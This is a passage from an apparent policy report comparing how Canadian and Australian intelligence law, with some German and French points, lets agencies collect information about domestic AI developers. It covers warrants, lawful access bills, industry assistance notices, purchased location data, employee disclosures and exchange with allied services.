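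For foreign datasets, the minister or a delegate, rather than a judge, gives permission for up to ten years, and the Commissioner must again approve it. CSIS must remove information that by its nature relates to a Canadian, which here includes Canadian corporations. The conversations might show how people use a released model, but almost nothing about its successor.

### What CSIS may tell a company

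Before 2024, CSIS had few ways to share classified findings with a company. A new provision, Section 19(2.1), lets it disclose information to any person or entity to build resilience against threats, if it has already given the information to a federal department that needs it. The information may not include personal details of a Canadian or of anyone in Canada, or the name of a Canadian company, unless that person or company is the recipient.

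CSIS told The Narwhal (2025), a Canadian news outlet, that it made 28 such disclosures in 2024. The recipients included communities, other governments, and industry and business partners.

CSIS could use this power to warn Cohere that a foreign hacking group was trying to steal model weights and to describe the group's methods, but not to identify a Cohere engineer who was helping the group. To do that, CSIS would need another ground for disclosure, such as a decision by the minister that disclosure is essential in the public interest and that this interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy. CSIS would then have to report the disclosure to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency. The new power mainly lets the government share information with companies. A company that receives a useful warning may well tell CSIS more in return, but it has no duty to.

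### CSE and the ban on targeting anyone in Canada

CSE collects foreign intelligence from communications networks and protects important computer systems. Section 22(1) of the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) says that CSE's activities in foreign intelligence, cybersecurity and both kinds of cyber operation "must not be directed at a Canadian or at any person in Canada". The Act defines "Canadian" to include a corporation "incorporated or continued under the laws of Canada or a province". "Continued" refers to a company that started abroad and later moved its registration to Canada, a case that Section 16 of the CSIS Act does not mention.

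Canadian statutes normally use "person" to include companies. The ban therefore probably also covers a foreign developer's unincorporated branch in Toronto, which Section 16 leaves exposed to CSIS. It certainly covers a foreign engineer who works there. The two statutes protect an AI company and its staff from foreign intelligence collection as follows:

| Person or company | CSIS under Section 16 | CSE |
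|---|---|---|
| Company incorporated in Canada, including a foreign developer's subsidiary | Protected | Protected |
| Foreign developer's unincorporated branch in Canada | Not protected | Probably protected |
| Canadian citizen or permanent resident | Protected | Protected anywhere |
| Foreign employee working in Canada | Not protected | Protected while in Canada |
| Foreign employee based abroad | Mostly out of reach | Not protected |

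If the merger with Aleph Alpha closes, these rules will treat the two halves of Cohere differently. The Heidelberg subsidiary will be a foreign company outside Canada, so CSE could in principle target it, though not a Canadian citizen who works there. The intelligence would have to concern international affairs, defence or security and match the government's priorities. The ban in Section 22(1) would not prevent Canada from spying on a company in which it is investing, though it would be strange to do so.

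The Act does not define "directed at". *CSE and Bill C-59 overview* (2017), on the intelligence blog Lux Ex Umbra, criticised this omission when the bill was before Parliament, because the limits on CSE depend on the phrase. But under the Act, information counts as incidentally acquired only if CSE did not deliberately seek it and did not direct the activity at the Canadian concerned. An analyst who searched foreign traffic for Cohere's name to learn about its research could hardly meet this test.

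CSE may use or keep incidental information that it has identified as relating to a Canadian only if the information is essential to international affairs, defence or security. It can disclose a company's identity only to designated recipients, and only if doing so is essential to one of those purposes or to cybersecurity. Under the rules before 2019, CSE's reports replaced names with phrases such as "a named Canadian" company, according to *Legislative Safeguards for Private Communications and Measures to Protect Information about Canadians*, by CSE's former watchdog, OCSEC.

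#### What CSE may still learn about a Canadian developer

Exceptions to the ban allow CSE to use public information and to test or evaluate "products, software and systems", including for vulnerabilities. CSE can therefore examine a model that Cohere has released. The testing exception is not limited to released products, but it gives CSE no right to demand a copy, so CSE would need Cohere's cooperation to test an unreleased model. CSE may also analyse information to advise ministers on the national security review of a foreign investment, so a foreign company's attempt to buy a Canadian developer could give the government a reason to study the developer's technology.

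A developer could invite CSE into its network. The defence minister would first have to designate the developer's systems as important to the government, and the developer would have to ask for help in writing. With the minister's authorisation and the Intelligence Commissioner's approval, CSE could acquire information stored on those systems or passing through them, initially for up to a year.

This would let CSE get closer to seeing a company's AI work than CSIS can, since CSE might work on the same servers that hold the training logs and weights. But it may acquire only information necessary to protect the systems, and may keep information relating to a Canadian only if it is essential for that purpose. It could copy a log to trace an intruder, but not to tell the government how well training was going.

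CSE also gives technical help to CSIS, the police and the armed forces, and the ban in Section 22(1) does not cover this work. When it helps CSIS, it has the same powers and limits as CSIS. It could therefore break into a Canadian company's computers under a Section 21 warrant in an espionage case.

### Who checks the agencies

Three independent bodies share oversight of CSIS and CSE. Federal Court judges decide on CSIS's warrants, production orders and Canadian datasets. The Intelligence Commissioner reviews whether ministers' conclusions are reasonable before most CSE authorisations for foreign intelligence and cybersecurity take effect. The Review Agency examines the work of both agencies afterwards and investigates complaints.

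The court refused CSIS requests in 2012, 2018 and 2020, and in 2013 it criticised CSIS for using allied services to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad. It publishes redacted reasons, so a Canadian developer can learn more about how judges read the law than a French one can from the CNCTR's classified doctrine.

The company still takes no part in a warrant hearing. In both the 2012 and 2020 cases, the court appointed independent lawyers, called *amici curiae*, to test the government's arguments. They can challenge CSIS's reading of the law, but they can't know what the company would have told the judge about its own research.

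The minister can extend a CSE authorisation for up to another year, or issue an emergency authorisation for five days, without review by the Commissioner. The ban on targeting Canadians applies in both cases. Bill C-70 introduced a requirement that Parliament review the CSIS Act every five years.

### The lawful access bills of 2025 and 2026

In Canada, "lawful access" means the ability of police and CSIS to obtain data from communications and internet companies under legal authority. The government first tried to widen it in 2025 through Bill C-2, a border security bill. After objections over privacy and constitutional rights, it moved the border and immigration measures into Bill C-12 and left lawful access out, according to Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026). The government introduced revised lawful access measures in Bill C-22 on 12 March 2026.

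The first part of Bill C-22 would let CSIS require telecommunications companies to confirm whether they serve a particular person or number. CSIS told a parliamentary committee that the bill would not expand its mandate or change what it can collect without a warrant (Government of Canada, *Key messages Bill C-22*, 2026).

The second part would create a new Act to ensure that "electronic service providers" can deliver data when CSIS or the police have authority to obtain it. Robertson (2026), of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, warned that the government could make providers build surveillance capabilities. A company with a public chatbot would probably count as a provider and might have to keep *metadata*, such as records of when people used the service. These duties would make it easier to investigate the chatbot's users, but would not give CSIS a new ground for demanding the company's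 weights or research plans.

The House of Commons passed the bill in June, after the government cut debate short. In November, a Senate committee adopted 11 amendments. One would require ministers to be satisfied that each obligation they impose on providers is necessary and proportionate. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a critic of the bill, reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) that this amendment passed ten to two against the wishes of the bill's sponsor. The committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to metadata that providers already collect. Geist notes that a senior police officer told the senators it would be "problematic" if a provider said that collecting metadata did not fit its business.

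The Senate passed the amended bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions (Geist 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). Senators had first rejected an amendment that would have barred using the new Act to force providers to decrypt data or weaken encryption. The messaging company Signal had told committees of both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

The bill then returned to the House of Commons, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's changes. The government supported eight of the committee's 11 amendments but opposed the requirement of necessity and proportionality. As of 6 December 2026 the bill was not law, so CSIS still had to rely on the warrants and production orders already in its Act.

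## Australia: protection for citizens and residents, and a separate test for security threats

Australian law shields domestic companies from foreign intelligence collection, as Canadian law does by expressly excluding corporations. The Australian protection has exceptions, though, and a company can lose it when control passes to foreigners. When investigating security threats, the domestic service can collect from a company it doesn't suspect, as long as a minister is satisfied that the company's computers hold intelligence on an important security matter.

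The three relevant agencies are ASIS, which gathers foreign intelligence from human sources; ASD, which gathers it from electronic signals; and ASIO, which deals with threats to security, mostly within Australia. The *Intelligence Services Act 2001* governs ASIS, ASD and a smaller agency for satellite imagery and mapping. ASIO has its own statute.

### Which companies count as Australian

The Intelligence Services Act directs ASIS and ASD to collect intelligence on "people or organisations outside Australia", so research at a laboratory in Sydney falls outside their main task. Even abroad, the Act requires each agency to get its minister's authorisation before using covert and intrusive methods to produce intelligence on an "Australian person".

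An Australian person is a citizen or a permanent resident, and Section 3 defines "permanent resident" to include a company incorporated in Australia. A company loses this status if a foreign government, a foreign individual or a group made up entirely of foreign individuals controls its activities or is in a position to do so.

The Parliament of Australia's *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979*, the ASIO Act, uses the same term more generously. Under that Act, a locally incorporated company loses its status only if a *foreign power* controls it, meaning a foreign government, a body that such a government directs or controls, or a foreign political organisation. The two definitions give different results for AI companies with foreign owners:

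| Company | Australian for ASIS and ASD | Australian for ASIO |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporated in Australia, controlled by Australians | Yes | Yes |
| Incorporated in Australia, controlled jointly by Australians and foreigners | Yes | Yes |
| Incorporated in Australia, controlled only by private foreigners | No | Yes |
| Incorporated in Australia, controlled by a foreign government | No | No |
| Foreign company's unincorporated branch | No | No |

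Suppose two Australians found an AI developer in Melbourne and later sell control to an American investor. The company's incorporation, staff and servers stay the same, but ASIS and ASD no longer have to treat it as Australian. The sale would make no difference in Canada. The Australian test is also awkward to apply to the subsidiary of a listed company, because someone has to decide which people ultimately control the parent and whether any of them is Australian.

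Citizens keep their protection wherever they live. A foreign engineer counts as a permanent resident only if they normally live in Australia and may stay indefinitely, so an engineer on a temporary work visa isn't an Australian person under either Act.

### What ASIS and ASD may do about an Australian developer

Before authorising collection on a particular Australian person, a minister must be satisfied that the person is, or is likely to be, involved in one of nine kinds of activity. These activities include acting for a foreign power, threatening security, helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, and committing a serious crime by transferring intellectual property. If the ground is a threat to security, the Attorney-General must also agree. An authorisation lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it.

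The first item on the Australian list is "activities that present a significant risk to the safety of any person", which requires no crime, foreign power or bad intent. Being good at AI is not on the list, but a developer training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fit those words. The German and Canadian lists of threats have no obvious place for such a developer.

Other parts of the Act prevent this item from becoming a general power to watch dangerous AI research. Under Section 11, ASIS and ASD may collect foreign intelligence only in the interests of Australia's national security, foreign relations or national economic well-being, and only as far as people or organisations outside Australia affect those interests. Section 12 forbids any activity that is not necessary for an agency's functions, unless another Act authorises it. A minister therefore could not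 use the safety ground against a Melbourne laboratory whose work had no foreign element. The case for using it would be stronger if the laboratory trained its model through an overseas subsidiary, or with a foreign partner that had a poor safety record.

The agencies also may not break into the Melbourne laboratory themselves. Section 14 protects their staff from liability for acts connected with overseas operations, but for acts inside Australia the protection is not intended to cover anything ASIO would need a warrant to do. The rules on Australians still apply when an agency asks a foreign service to do the work. If ASD asks an allied agency to spy on an Australian company by covert and intrusive means, it needs the same authorisation as if it did the spying itself.

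ASIS can act without its minister's authorisation in one case. Under Section 13B, it may produce intelligence on an Australian to support ASIO, normally after ASIO has asked in writing. It may not use methods for which ASIO would need a warrant, so this route suits talking to people rather than hacking. For example, an ASIS officer might ask a source abroad whether a foreign service has recruited someone at the laboratory.

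#### Information that ASD has already collected

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Rules to Protect the Privacy of Australians 2021* apply once the agency holds foreign intelligence that concerns an Australian person. If nationality is unclear, analysts presume that anyone in Australia is Australian and that anyone outside is not, unless there is evidence to the contrary. An engineer in Australia on a temporary visa is therefore presumed Australian if the agency does not know their status. An Australian company's overseas staff may be wrongly presumed foreign, much as the BND's filters may misclassify a German laboratory's emails.

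ASD may keep the information if it needs it to perform its functions. It may pass it on in several situations, including when removing the part about the Australian would significantly reduce the information's usefulness for national security or for "maintaining Australia's national economic well-being". If ASD intercepted a foreign ministry's assessment of an Australian company's next model, the company's name would be the most useful part, and an analyst could easily justify leaving it in. Canada's CSE must show that such information is "essential", and economic well-being is not among its purposes.

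The rules are looser still for reports to ASIO, ASIS and the Office of National Intelligence, which writes assessments for the government. ASD may send them information about an Australian as long as it appears to relate to their work. The Australian rules therefore make it difficult to look for information about a domestic developer, but fairly easy to share information already obtained. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official who inspects the agencies, has access to everything ASD holds on Australians under its foreign intelligence function.

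ASD can also advise a developer on protecting its systems. Since 2024 the Intelligence Services Act has largely limited ASD to cybersecurity purposes when it handles certain information that companies provide about cyber incidents. This gives an AI company a reason to report a theft of model weights candidly. Bitkom feared that German companies would lose that reason under Germany's own reform. The Australian restriction also makes the reports a poor source for anyone in government who wants to follow the company's research.

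### ASIO and the meaning of "security"

ASIO's main function is to obtain, correlate and evaluate "intelligence relevant to security". The provisions described here are from the ASIO Act as it stood on 30 November 2024. The Federal Register of Legislation lists a newer version, dated 16 November 2026. The most important amendment since 2024 concerns compulsory questioning.

"Security" means protecting Australia and its people from espionage, sabotage, politically motivated violence, the promotion of communal violence, attacks on the defence system, and foreign interference. It also covers serious threats to the country's borders. As in Germany and Canada, an AI model does not fall within the definition merely because it is dangerous. The Act excludes lawful advocacy, protest and dissent.

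*Foreign interference* is the broadest of these for an AI company. It covers activities relating to Australia that someone carries out for a foreign power, with its money or in active collaboration with it. The activities must also either involve a threat to a person or be clandestine or deceptive. If they are clandestine or deceptive, they must also serve intelligence purposes, aim to affect politics or otherwise harm Australia's interests. An engineer who secretly copied weights for a foreign government would clearly qualify. An investor who hid a foreign government's backing to buy into a laboratory might also qualify. A private competitor's theft would not qualify unless a foreign power was behind it.

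The definition also covers carrying out Australia's responsibilities to other countries concerning the same threats. This matters because the leading developers in Australia are American companies with only local offices there. If a foreign service tried to gain access to a Californian laboratory's models through its Sydney staff, ASIO could investigate to protect the United States as well as Australia.

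"Relevant to security" is a looser standard than "strictly necessary", which limits Canada's CSIS. ASIO could argue that it has to know which Australian laboratories hold valuable models to work out where spies will try to get in. That argument would support asking a company for a briefing, but hardly for monthly test results. The head of ASIO must also take reasonable steps to limit the agency's work to what its functions require.

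### Who issues warrants, and on what test

No judge is involved in an ordinary ASIO warrant. ASIO's head applies to the Attorney-General, who is a member of the government, and the application must set out the facts that make the warrant necessary. In an emergency ASIO's head can issue most kinds of warrant for up to 48 hours. What the Attorney-General has to be satisfied of depends on the method:

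| Warrant | Main test | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Search of premises | Access will substantially assist collection on a matter important to security | 90 days |
| Access to a computer | Same as for a search | 6 months |
| Listening, video or tracking device | A suspect is the target, or uses the place or object | 6 months |
| Several methods against one named person | The person is a suspect, and the warrant will substantially assist | 6 months |

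ASIO can bug an office only if it reasonably suspects a particular person of engaging in, or being likely to engage in, activities prejudicial to security. To search the office or hack its servers, it need only show that the records or data there will help with an important matter, even if the owner is innocent. For example, if ASIO were investigating a foreign intelligence officer who had been cultivating an AI developer's researchers, it could seek access to the developer's servers to find out what the officer had obtained, without suspecting the company or telling it.

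The computer warrant is well suited to searching an AI laboratory. The Act defines a computer as one or more computers, systems or networks, so a single warrant can cover a whole training cluster. The definition of "data" includes computer programs and, on an ordinary reading, covers code and model weights. ASIO must search for data relevant to the matter named in the warrant, but it may copy any data it finds that appears relevant to its lawful collection of intelligence. An officer looking for traces of a theft could copy a test report if it helped to show what a foreign power might be seeking, but not just because it was interesting.

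ASIO has unusually wide freedom to pass on what it learns about AI companies. It may give a minister or a government department information obtained in performing its functions, if the information relates to the recipient's responsibilities and ASIO's head is satisfied that "the national interest requires the communication". If ASIO came across evidence of a dangerous unreleased model during a spy case, it could therefore tell the minister responsible for AI. The BND would have to meet a much higher threshold to give a regulator personal data from its bulk interception.

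A company can also help voluntarily. Section 21A protects it from civil liability when it does what ASIO's head has asked, provided it commits no offence and causes no serious damage to property. The section also protects people who approach ASIO unasked, if they reasonably believe their information will assist it. An engineer who gave ASIO an internal report on an attempted theft could rely on this protection against a claim for breach of contract, but one who was worried only about the model's safety would have to explain how that concern related to security.

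Much therefore depends on how one minister, the Attorney-General, interprets the Act. The Inspector-General can examine an application afterwards, but Australia has no independent decision-maker, like Canada's Federal Court, to decide whether a warrant against a company should be issued.

### Foreign intelligence warrants inside Australia

ASIO may also collect foreign intelligence inside Australia, where ASIS and ASD can do little. Section 27A lets the Attorney-General issue a warrant on the advice of the defence or foreign minister. The collection must serve national security, foreign relations or national economic well-being, but nobody has to pose a threat. ASIO can use the same methods as in a security case, including searches and hacking.

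The Act defines foreign intelligence as intelligence about people or organisations outside Australia. Information about a San Francisco laboratory's progress qualifies, so the law would in principle let ASIO look for it on computers in Sydney. An Australian government is very unlikely to treat a close ally's company this way, but a Chinese developer's local office would be a more realistic target.

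ASIO may not request such a warrant to collect information about a citizen or permanent resident unless it reasonably suspects them of acting for, or on behalf of, a foreign power. Because "permanent resident" includes companies, this rule protects an Australian AI developer from a warrant meant to measure its progress for the sake of the economy. It also protects the local subsidiary of a private American laboratory, but not the parent. The Attorney-General can add conditions to the warrant that limit how much information ASIO collects and keeps about other Australians.

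The exception for agents of a foreign power dates from 2021. Before then, ASIS could obtain authorisation to collect intelligence on an Australian agent of a foreign power who was overseas, but no foreign intelligence warrant could cover the same person in Australia. The exception could apply to a company that was secretly training a model for a foreign government. An ordinary contract to supply software to a foreign ministry should not be enough, because a supplier does not usually act on its customer's behalf.

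Section 27B lets the Attorney-General authorise the collection of foreign intelligence on a given subject by methods that need no warrant, such as speaking to willing sources. Section 27B does not repeat the rule on Australians. ASIO could use it to ask an Australian company's researchers what they know about a competitor abroad. The competitor would be the subject of the collection, so the Australian company's own plans should come up only in passing.

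### Industry assistance notices

Two laws from 2018 reach companies more openly. The first began as the *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Bill 2018*, which Parliament passed mainly because encryption was making intercepted messages unreadable. It created three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks a company to help voluntarily. ASIO, ASIS, ASD and the police can make one.
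- A technical assistance notice obliges a company to give help that it is already able to give. Only ASIO and certain law enforcement agencies can issue one.
- A technical capability notice obliges a company to build a new means of helping. The Attorney-General issues it at the request of ASIO or one of those agencies, and the communications minister must approve.

The law applies to "designated communications providers", which include anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia. A public chatbot is almost certainly such a service, wherever its developer is based. A data centre that hosts the chatbot is probably covered too, because the law includes services that facilitate an electronic service. The law also covers companies that develop software likely to be used in connection with an electronic service. This includes work before release, so a developer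 could be a provider because of its next model as well as its current one. The German duties for digital services do not seem to go that far.

A notice can require technical information, which may include source code, and help with testing or removing electronic protection. If ASIO had a warrant for a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, it could make the developer retrieve them and explain how its systems store them. If the investigation involved an attack on a new model, ASIO might also ask how the model's safeguards work.

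But a compulsory notice from ASIO must relate to safeguarding national security, and its demands must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. The notice can't replace a warrant that ASIO would otherwise need. ASIO needs a warrant to enter a company's servers and copy their contents, so a notice alone would probably not be enough to obtain model weights or a full set of training logs. The law also forbids agencies to make a company build a systemic weakness into its products. Because of these limits, notices are useful for supplementing an investigation but not very useful for following research.

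The voluntary request matters more for visibility into AI companies, because ASIS can make one in the interests of national economic well-being. A willing developer could give technical help with some protection from liability. The help must relate to the agency's functions, which for ASIS means foreign intelligence, so ASIS could not properly use a request to learn about the developer's own progress.

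### The critical infrastructure law

The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* is meant to protect services such as electricity, hospitals and communications. Since 2021 it has also covered data storage and processing. The Act applies to a commercial data centre that knowingly serves a government customer, or holds important data for another critical infrastructure operator, including personal information on at least 20,000 people.

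The ordinary definition does not cover an AI developer that trains models on its own computers, because the developer doesn't store or process data for anyone else. If it rents space in a data centre that also serves government departments, the duties fall mainly on the data centre's operator. If a developer runs a model for the tax office on its own servers, the definition might cover that part of its business. The minister can also privately declare an asset critical if it is in a listed sector and is important enough to national security. This would be the simplest way to cover a large training cluster, though someone would have to explain why a cluster with no outside customers belongs to the data-processing sector.

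Operators of qualifying assets must provide details of ownership and control, and report cyber incidents to ASD within 12 or 72 hours, depending on their effect. The Department of Home Affairs can demand further information or documents that may be relevant to its work under the Act. After a serious incident, the minister can authorise stronger measures and, as a last resort, have ASD intervene in the company's systems. The government would therefore learn quickly of a theft of weights from a covered data centre, but the incident rules would not require the operator to report a successful training run.

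Only one compulsory power in the Australian statutes considered here could give an intelligence agency continuing technical information about a domestic AI facility. The minister can declare the most important assets "systems of national significance". The department can then require their operators to send periodic reports of technical data about how the systems are running or, as a fallback, to install software that transmits such data to ASD. If a training cluster had this status, ASD might receive a steady stream of logs and could notice when a large job began. The reports must not contain personal information, and their purpose is to detect attacks, so they would show little about what the model could do.

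### Compulsory questioning

ASIO can also obtain a warrant to make a person answer questions and hand over records. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026) reports that Parliament passed a law expanding this power on 20 August 2026. ASIO could previously question adults about espionage, foreign interference and politically motivated violence. The new law adds sabotage, communal violence, attacks on the defence system and serious threats to the borders.

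The person questioned need not be a suspect. Refusing to give information or produce a record carries up to five years in prison, and the person may not tell others about the questioning. ASIO can question an adult for up to 24 hours, in eight-hour blocks. It could use a questioning warrant to have a laboratory's head of security explain which files a spy had taken and what the stolen model could do. For a specific incident, this may be the quickest way to get a full answer, because an expert can explain in an hour what investigators might take weeks to work out from logs. The addition of sabotage as a ground for questioning would matter if someone had secretly tampered with a model's training.

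In June 2026, after public opposition and resistance in Parliament, the government dropped its plan to make the powers permanent. They will lapse three years after the law commences. The Greens' *Labor and Coalition to guillotine super-sized ASIO secret interrogation powers* (2026) complained that the government was rushing the bill through the Senate with little scrutiny. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's *Advisory report on the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2)* (2026) had asked the government to clarify that the questioning matters do not extend to Australia's responsibilities to other countries. On that reading, ASIO could question Sydney staff about espionage against Australia, but not solely to help protect an American parent company.

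### The Richardson review and the unfinished rewrite

The division between ASIO and the foreign agencies goes back to royal commissions of the 1970s and 1980s. In 2018 the government asked Dennis Richardson, a former head of ASIO, to review the whole legal framework. He delivered his report in December 2019, and the government published an unclassified version a year later.

Richardson concluded that the law should continue to separate foreign from security intelligence and to treat Australians differently from foreigners. Technology had made these boundaries harder to apply, but he thought the reasons for them remained. He rejected a single statute for all the agencies and wanted ministers to keep authorising ASIO's warrants. The 2021 exception for Australians who act for a foreign power came from his review. The exception is narrow, and nothing in his approach supports letting foreign intelligence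 agencies follow the ordinary work of Australian companies.

His largest proposal was to replace the country's overlapping surveillance laws with one new Act. Work began in 2020 and was supposed to take two years. In early 2026 it was still unfinished, after moving from the Department of Home Affairs to the Attorney-General's Department and back, according to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose*. The Monitor, Jake Blight, who reviews security laws for the government, called the reform long overdue.

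Blight examined covert cyber powers that belong to the federal police and the criminal intelligence commission, not to ASIO. He found that the warrant system for these powers, designed over a century ago for physical searches, was unfit for methods that secretly collect large amounts of data. He proposed that retired judges issue the warrants with independent technical advice, and that public interest monitors take part. In its February 2026 response, the government only "noted" these proposals but acknowledged that they might apply to a wide range of surveillance powers.

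If Parliament extended them to ASIO, someone other than a minister would decide whether ASIO could enter an AI company's training cluster, and a technical adviser could point out that ASIO needed the access logs and not the weights. That would conflict with Richardson's advice to leave the decision with ministers. Parliament has meanwhile strengthened after-the-fact oversight through the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025*, whose first schedule took effect on 4 June 2026.

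## Information that arrives without targeting the company

An agency that may not target a domestic AI developer can still read its publications, buy data about its staff, listen to an employee who comes forward, or receive a report from an allied service. Most legal protections for companies apply when an agency uses an intrusive method against someone. They have much less effect on information that someone else has already gathered, so the agency's mandate and the rules on keeping and sharing information matter more.

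### Published material

AI developers publish research papers, patent applications and job advertisements, and some publish their models' weights. An analyst who saw a company advertising for engineers to run a much larger training cluster could infer that it planned a larger model, but the advertisements would not show how well the training was going.

None of the four countries requires a warrant to read a public website, but each agency's mandate still limits what it may collect. Canada's CSIS may collect only what is strictly necessary to investigate a threat. Germany's BND is a foreign intelligence service, so it would find it hard to justify keeping a file on a Heidelberg company's papers, even if they all came from the company's own website.

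The rules on processing such material are looser. Section 52 of the July draft of the new BND Act would let the BND process publicly accessible data without limits. Schantz warns that the provision does not rule out using AI to search the whole internet.

Publicly accessible data can include files that a company never meant to publish, such as training logs that hackers stole and posted online. *Innenministerium lässt Datenkäufe in der Grauzone* (Dachwitz, 2026) quotes the draft's explanatory notes, which list leaked data on the internet among the collections that the BND may pass to other bodies. If a foreign state had stolen the logs, the BND would have a good reason to examine them. Without a foreign link, it is unclear how the logs would fall within its mandate.

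### Purchased data

An automatic auction often decides which advertisement a phone app shows. Bidders can receive the phone's location, its advertising identifier and the name of the app. *Informationsbeschaffung mit der Kreditkarte* (Ruckerbauer and Wetzling 2024) explains that data brokers also take part in these auctions and sell what they learn. An intelligence service can bid in the auctions itself, buy a finished dataset or subscribe to one that the broker keeps updating. An investigative team in the Netherlands obtained a dataset with the movements of four million Dutch phones.

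An analyst could use such location data to identify phones that are regularly at an AI laboratory during working hours and track them to a data centre, an investor's office or a foreign embassy. The analyst might also notice several researchers moving to a competitor, but could not learn a model's test results from the data.

Intelligence services call this practice ADINT, short for advertising-based intelligence. In 2024 Ruckerbauer and Wetzling knew of no public case of a German service buying such data, but they thought it was probably happening because the government's notes to an earlier bill mentioned buying large advertising databases. The notes to the July 2026 draft mention purchases in several places, and Schantz concludes from this that buying data is a normal working method of the BND. The government will not say whether its services buy data, and there is no public evidence that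 they have bought any about an AI company.

The debate in Germany is mainly about the legal basis. The office of the federal data protection commissioner told Dachwitz that the government relies on the general clauses that let the BfV and the BND collect information, and that the July draft hardly changed them. The commissioner considers these clauses insufficient and wants an explicit rule. Under the general clauses, the services need no approval before they buy data, and Ruckerbauer and Wetzling found the later checks inadequate too. The 2021 Act's ban on collecting domestic companies' data covers bulk interception but not purchases. Of the four tests, the mandate is therefore the main one that still applies in practice.

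Schantz proposes that the state should be allowed to buy data only if it could lawfully have collected the same data itself. Under that rule, the BND could not buy location data on a Heidelberg laboratory's researchers if it had no right to track their phones.

The bill still had no rule on purchases in October, according to Dachwitz's *Opposition kritisiert ungeregelte Überwachung mit Werbedaten* (2026). Konstantin von Notz of the Greens would accept purchases under clear rules, while Clara Bünger of the Left would allow them at most when a service had no other way to identify or find a person. The coalition's late amendments dealt mainly with other subjects, such as organised crime and video surveillance (*An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*). The 2026 law therefore does not appear to settle the question, and the services will probably keep relying on the general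 clauses until a court rules on them.

Canadian law is more explicit about purchased data. The CSE Act treats information that the public can buy as publicly available, unless a Canadian or a person in Canada has a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. A database of chip imports would probably count as publicly available, but a record of an engineer's movements probably would not. CSIS has separate rules for datasets of personal information. Neither the Australian rules on covert and intrusive methods nor the French list of techniques mentions buying data, so an agency in either country could argue that it needs no authorisation to do so.

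### Employees who come forward

An engineer at an AI laboratory could tell an intelligence officer more in one conversation than a data broker's whole dataset would show. The engineer might, for example, describe how an unreleased model performed in tests. Agencies in the four countries do not need a warrant to listen to someone who approaches them, but they do need a reason within their mandates to record what they hear. They clearly have one if the engineer warns that a colleague is copying model weights for a foreign state, but may not if the warning is that the next model is surprisingly capable.

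If the officer asks the engineer to bring next month's test results, the engineer becomes an informant and the agency is now directing collection at the company. In Canada, Section 16(2) of the CSIS Act would forbid this if the purpose was foreign intelligence. Germany's BfV would need a threat within its mandate and have to meet its conditions for using informants. French law is more permissive, because the oversight commission, the CNCTR, gives opinions on technical methods but not on the recruitment of human sources. The Internal Security Code also denies the commission any material that could reveal a service's sources.

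The engineer also takes a legal risk. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, which applies in Germany and France, lets people disclose a secret to reveal misconduct or illegal activity if they act in the public interest. A lawful but alarming research result does not obviously count as misconduct. Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to designated authorities, and Germany's main external reporting office is part of the Federal Office of Justice, not an intelligence service. Canada's Criminal Code forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting an offence to people who enforce the law. An engineer who went to CSIS might not be protected, because CSIS gathers intelligence rather than enforcing the law, and the engineer may have no offence to report.

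Australia offers the clearest protection. Section 21A of the ASIO Act covers people who approach ASIO unasked, provided their information helps ASIO with its functions. None of these rules gives a researcher a secure way to tell an intelligence agency about worrying progress that breaks no law and involves no foreign power.

### Allied services

A report from an ally could contain much more than purchased data, because a foreign service may be free to intercept or hack where the domestic agency is not. A laboratory in Heidelberg is foreign to France's DGSE, just as Mistral is to Germany's BND. If each service collected on the other country's developer and they swapped reports, both governments could learn things they would have struggled to collect lawfully at home.

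There is no public evidence that any services have traded information about AI companies in this way, but ordinary exchange is well documented, and tips from foreign services have helped to prevent several attacks in Germany. Allies have also shown an interest in companies. In 2015 German media reported that the American signals intelligence agency, the NSA, had given the BND search terms for European firms, including the aerospace group EADS. The NSA was trying to use German interception for its own purposes, not supplying the BND with information about German companies.

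The BND has a lot to offer in exchange. In 2020 it was already collecting 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at DE-CIX, the Frankfurt internet hub, according to Thorsten Wetzling in interface's *Germany's Reform of Foreign and Military Intelligence*.

#### Asking an ally to collect

In its 2020 judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht ruled out circular exchange (*Ringtausch*). The Basic Law allows the BND to work with foreign services, and the court accepted that this can be essential to Germany's security. But the BND may not weaken the protection against domestic surveillance by freely receiving what foreign services have collected by targeting Germany. The state must also protect people under its jurisdiction from foreign surveillance that violates their fundamental rights. If the BND asked the DGSE to intercept a Heidelberg laboratory's emails, it would be inviting surveillance that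 the state is supposed to protect the laboratory from.

The judgment also covers searches that the BND runs on its data for a partner. The BND must check the partner's search terms and filter out the communications of Germans and of people in Germany. The partner must promise to delete any that get through.

Schantz doubts that the July draft respected these limits. It allowed the BND to give foreign services unfiltered communications, including purely domestic ones. He could not see how the draft's conditions for cooperation would work if nobody had looked at the data first. An ally could then find a German developer's emails in the raw data and send the BND an assessment based on them, even though the BND was not allowed to read the emails itself.

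Canada's Federal Court dealt with requests CSIS had made to allies. In 2007 CSIS applied for a warrant to intercept suspects' communications abroad. Justice Blanchard refused because intercepting the communications without the consent of the countries concerned would violate their sovereignty, and Parliament had not expressly authorised such a violation. The government's lawyers then advised CSIS in October 2008 that it needed no warrant to ask a foreign agency to intercept a target's communications outside Canada.

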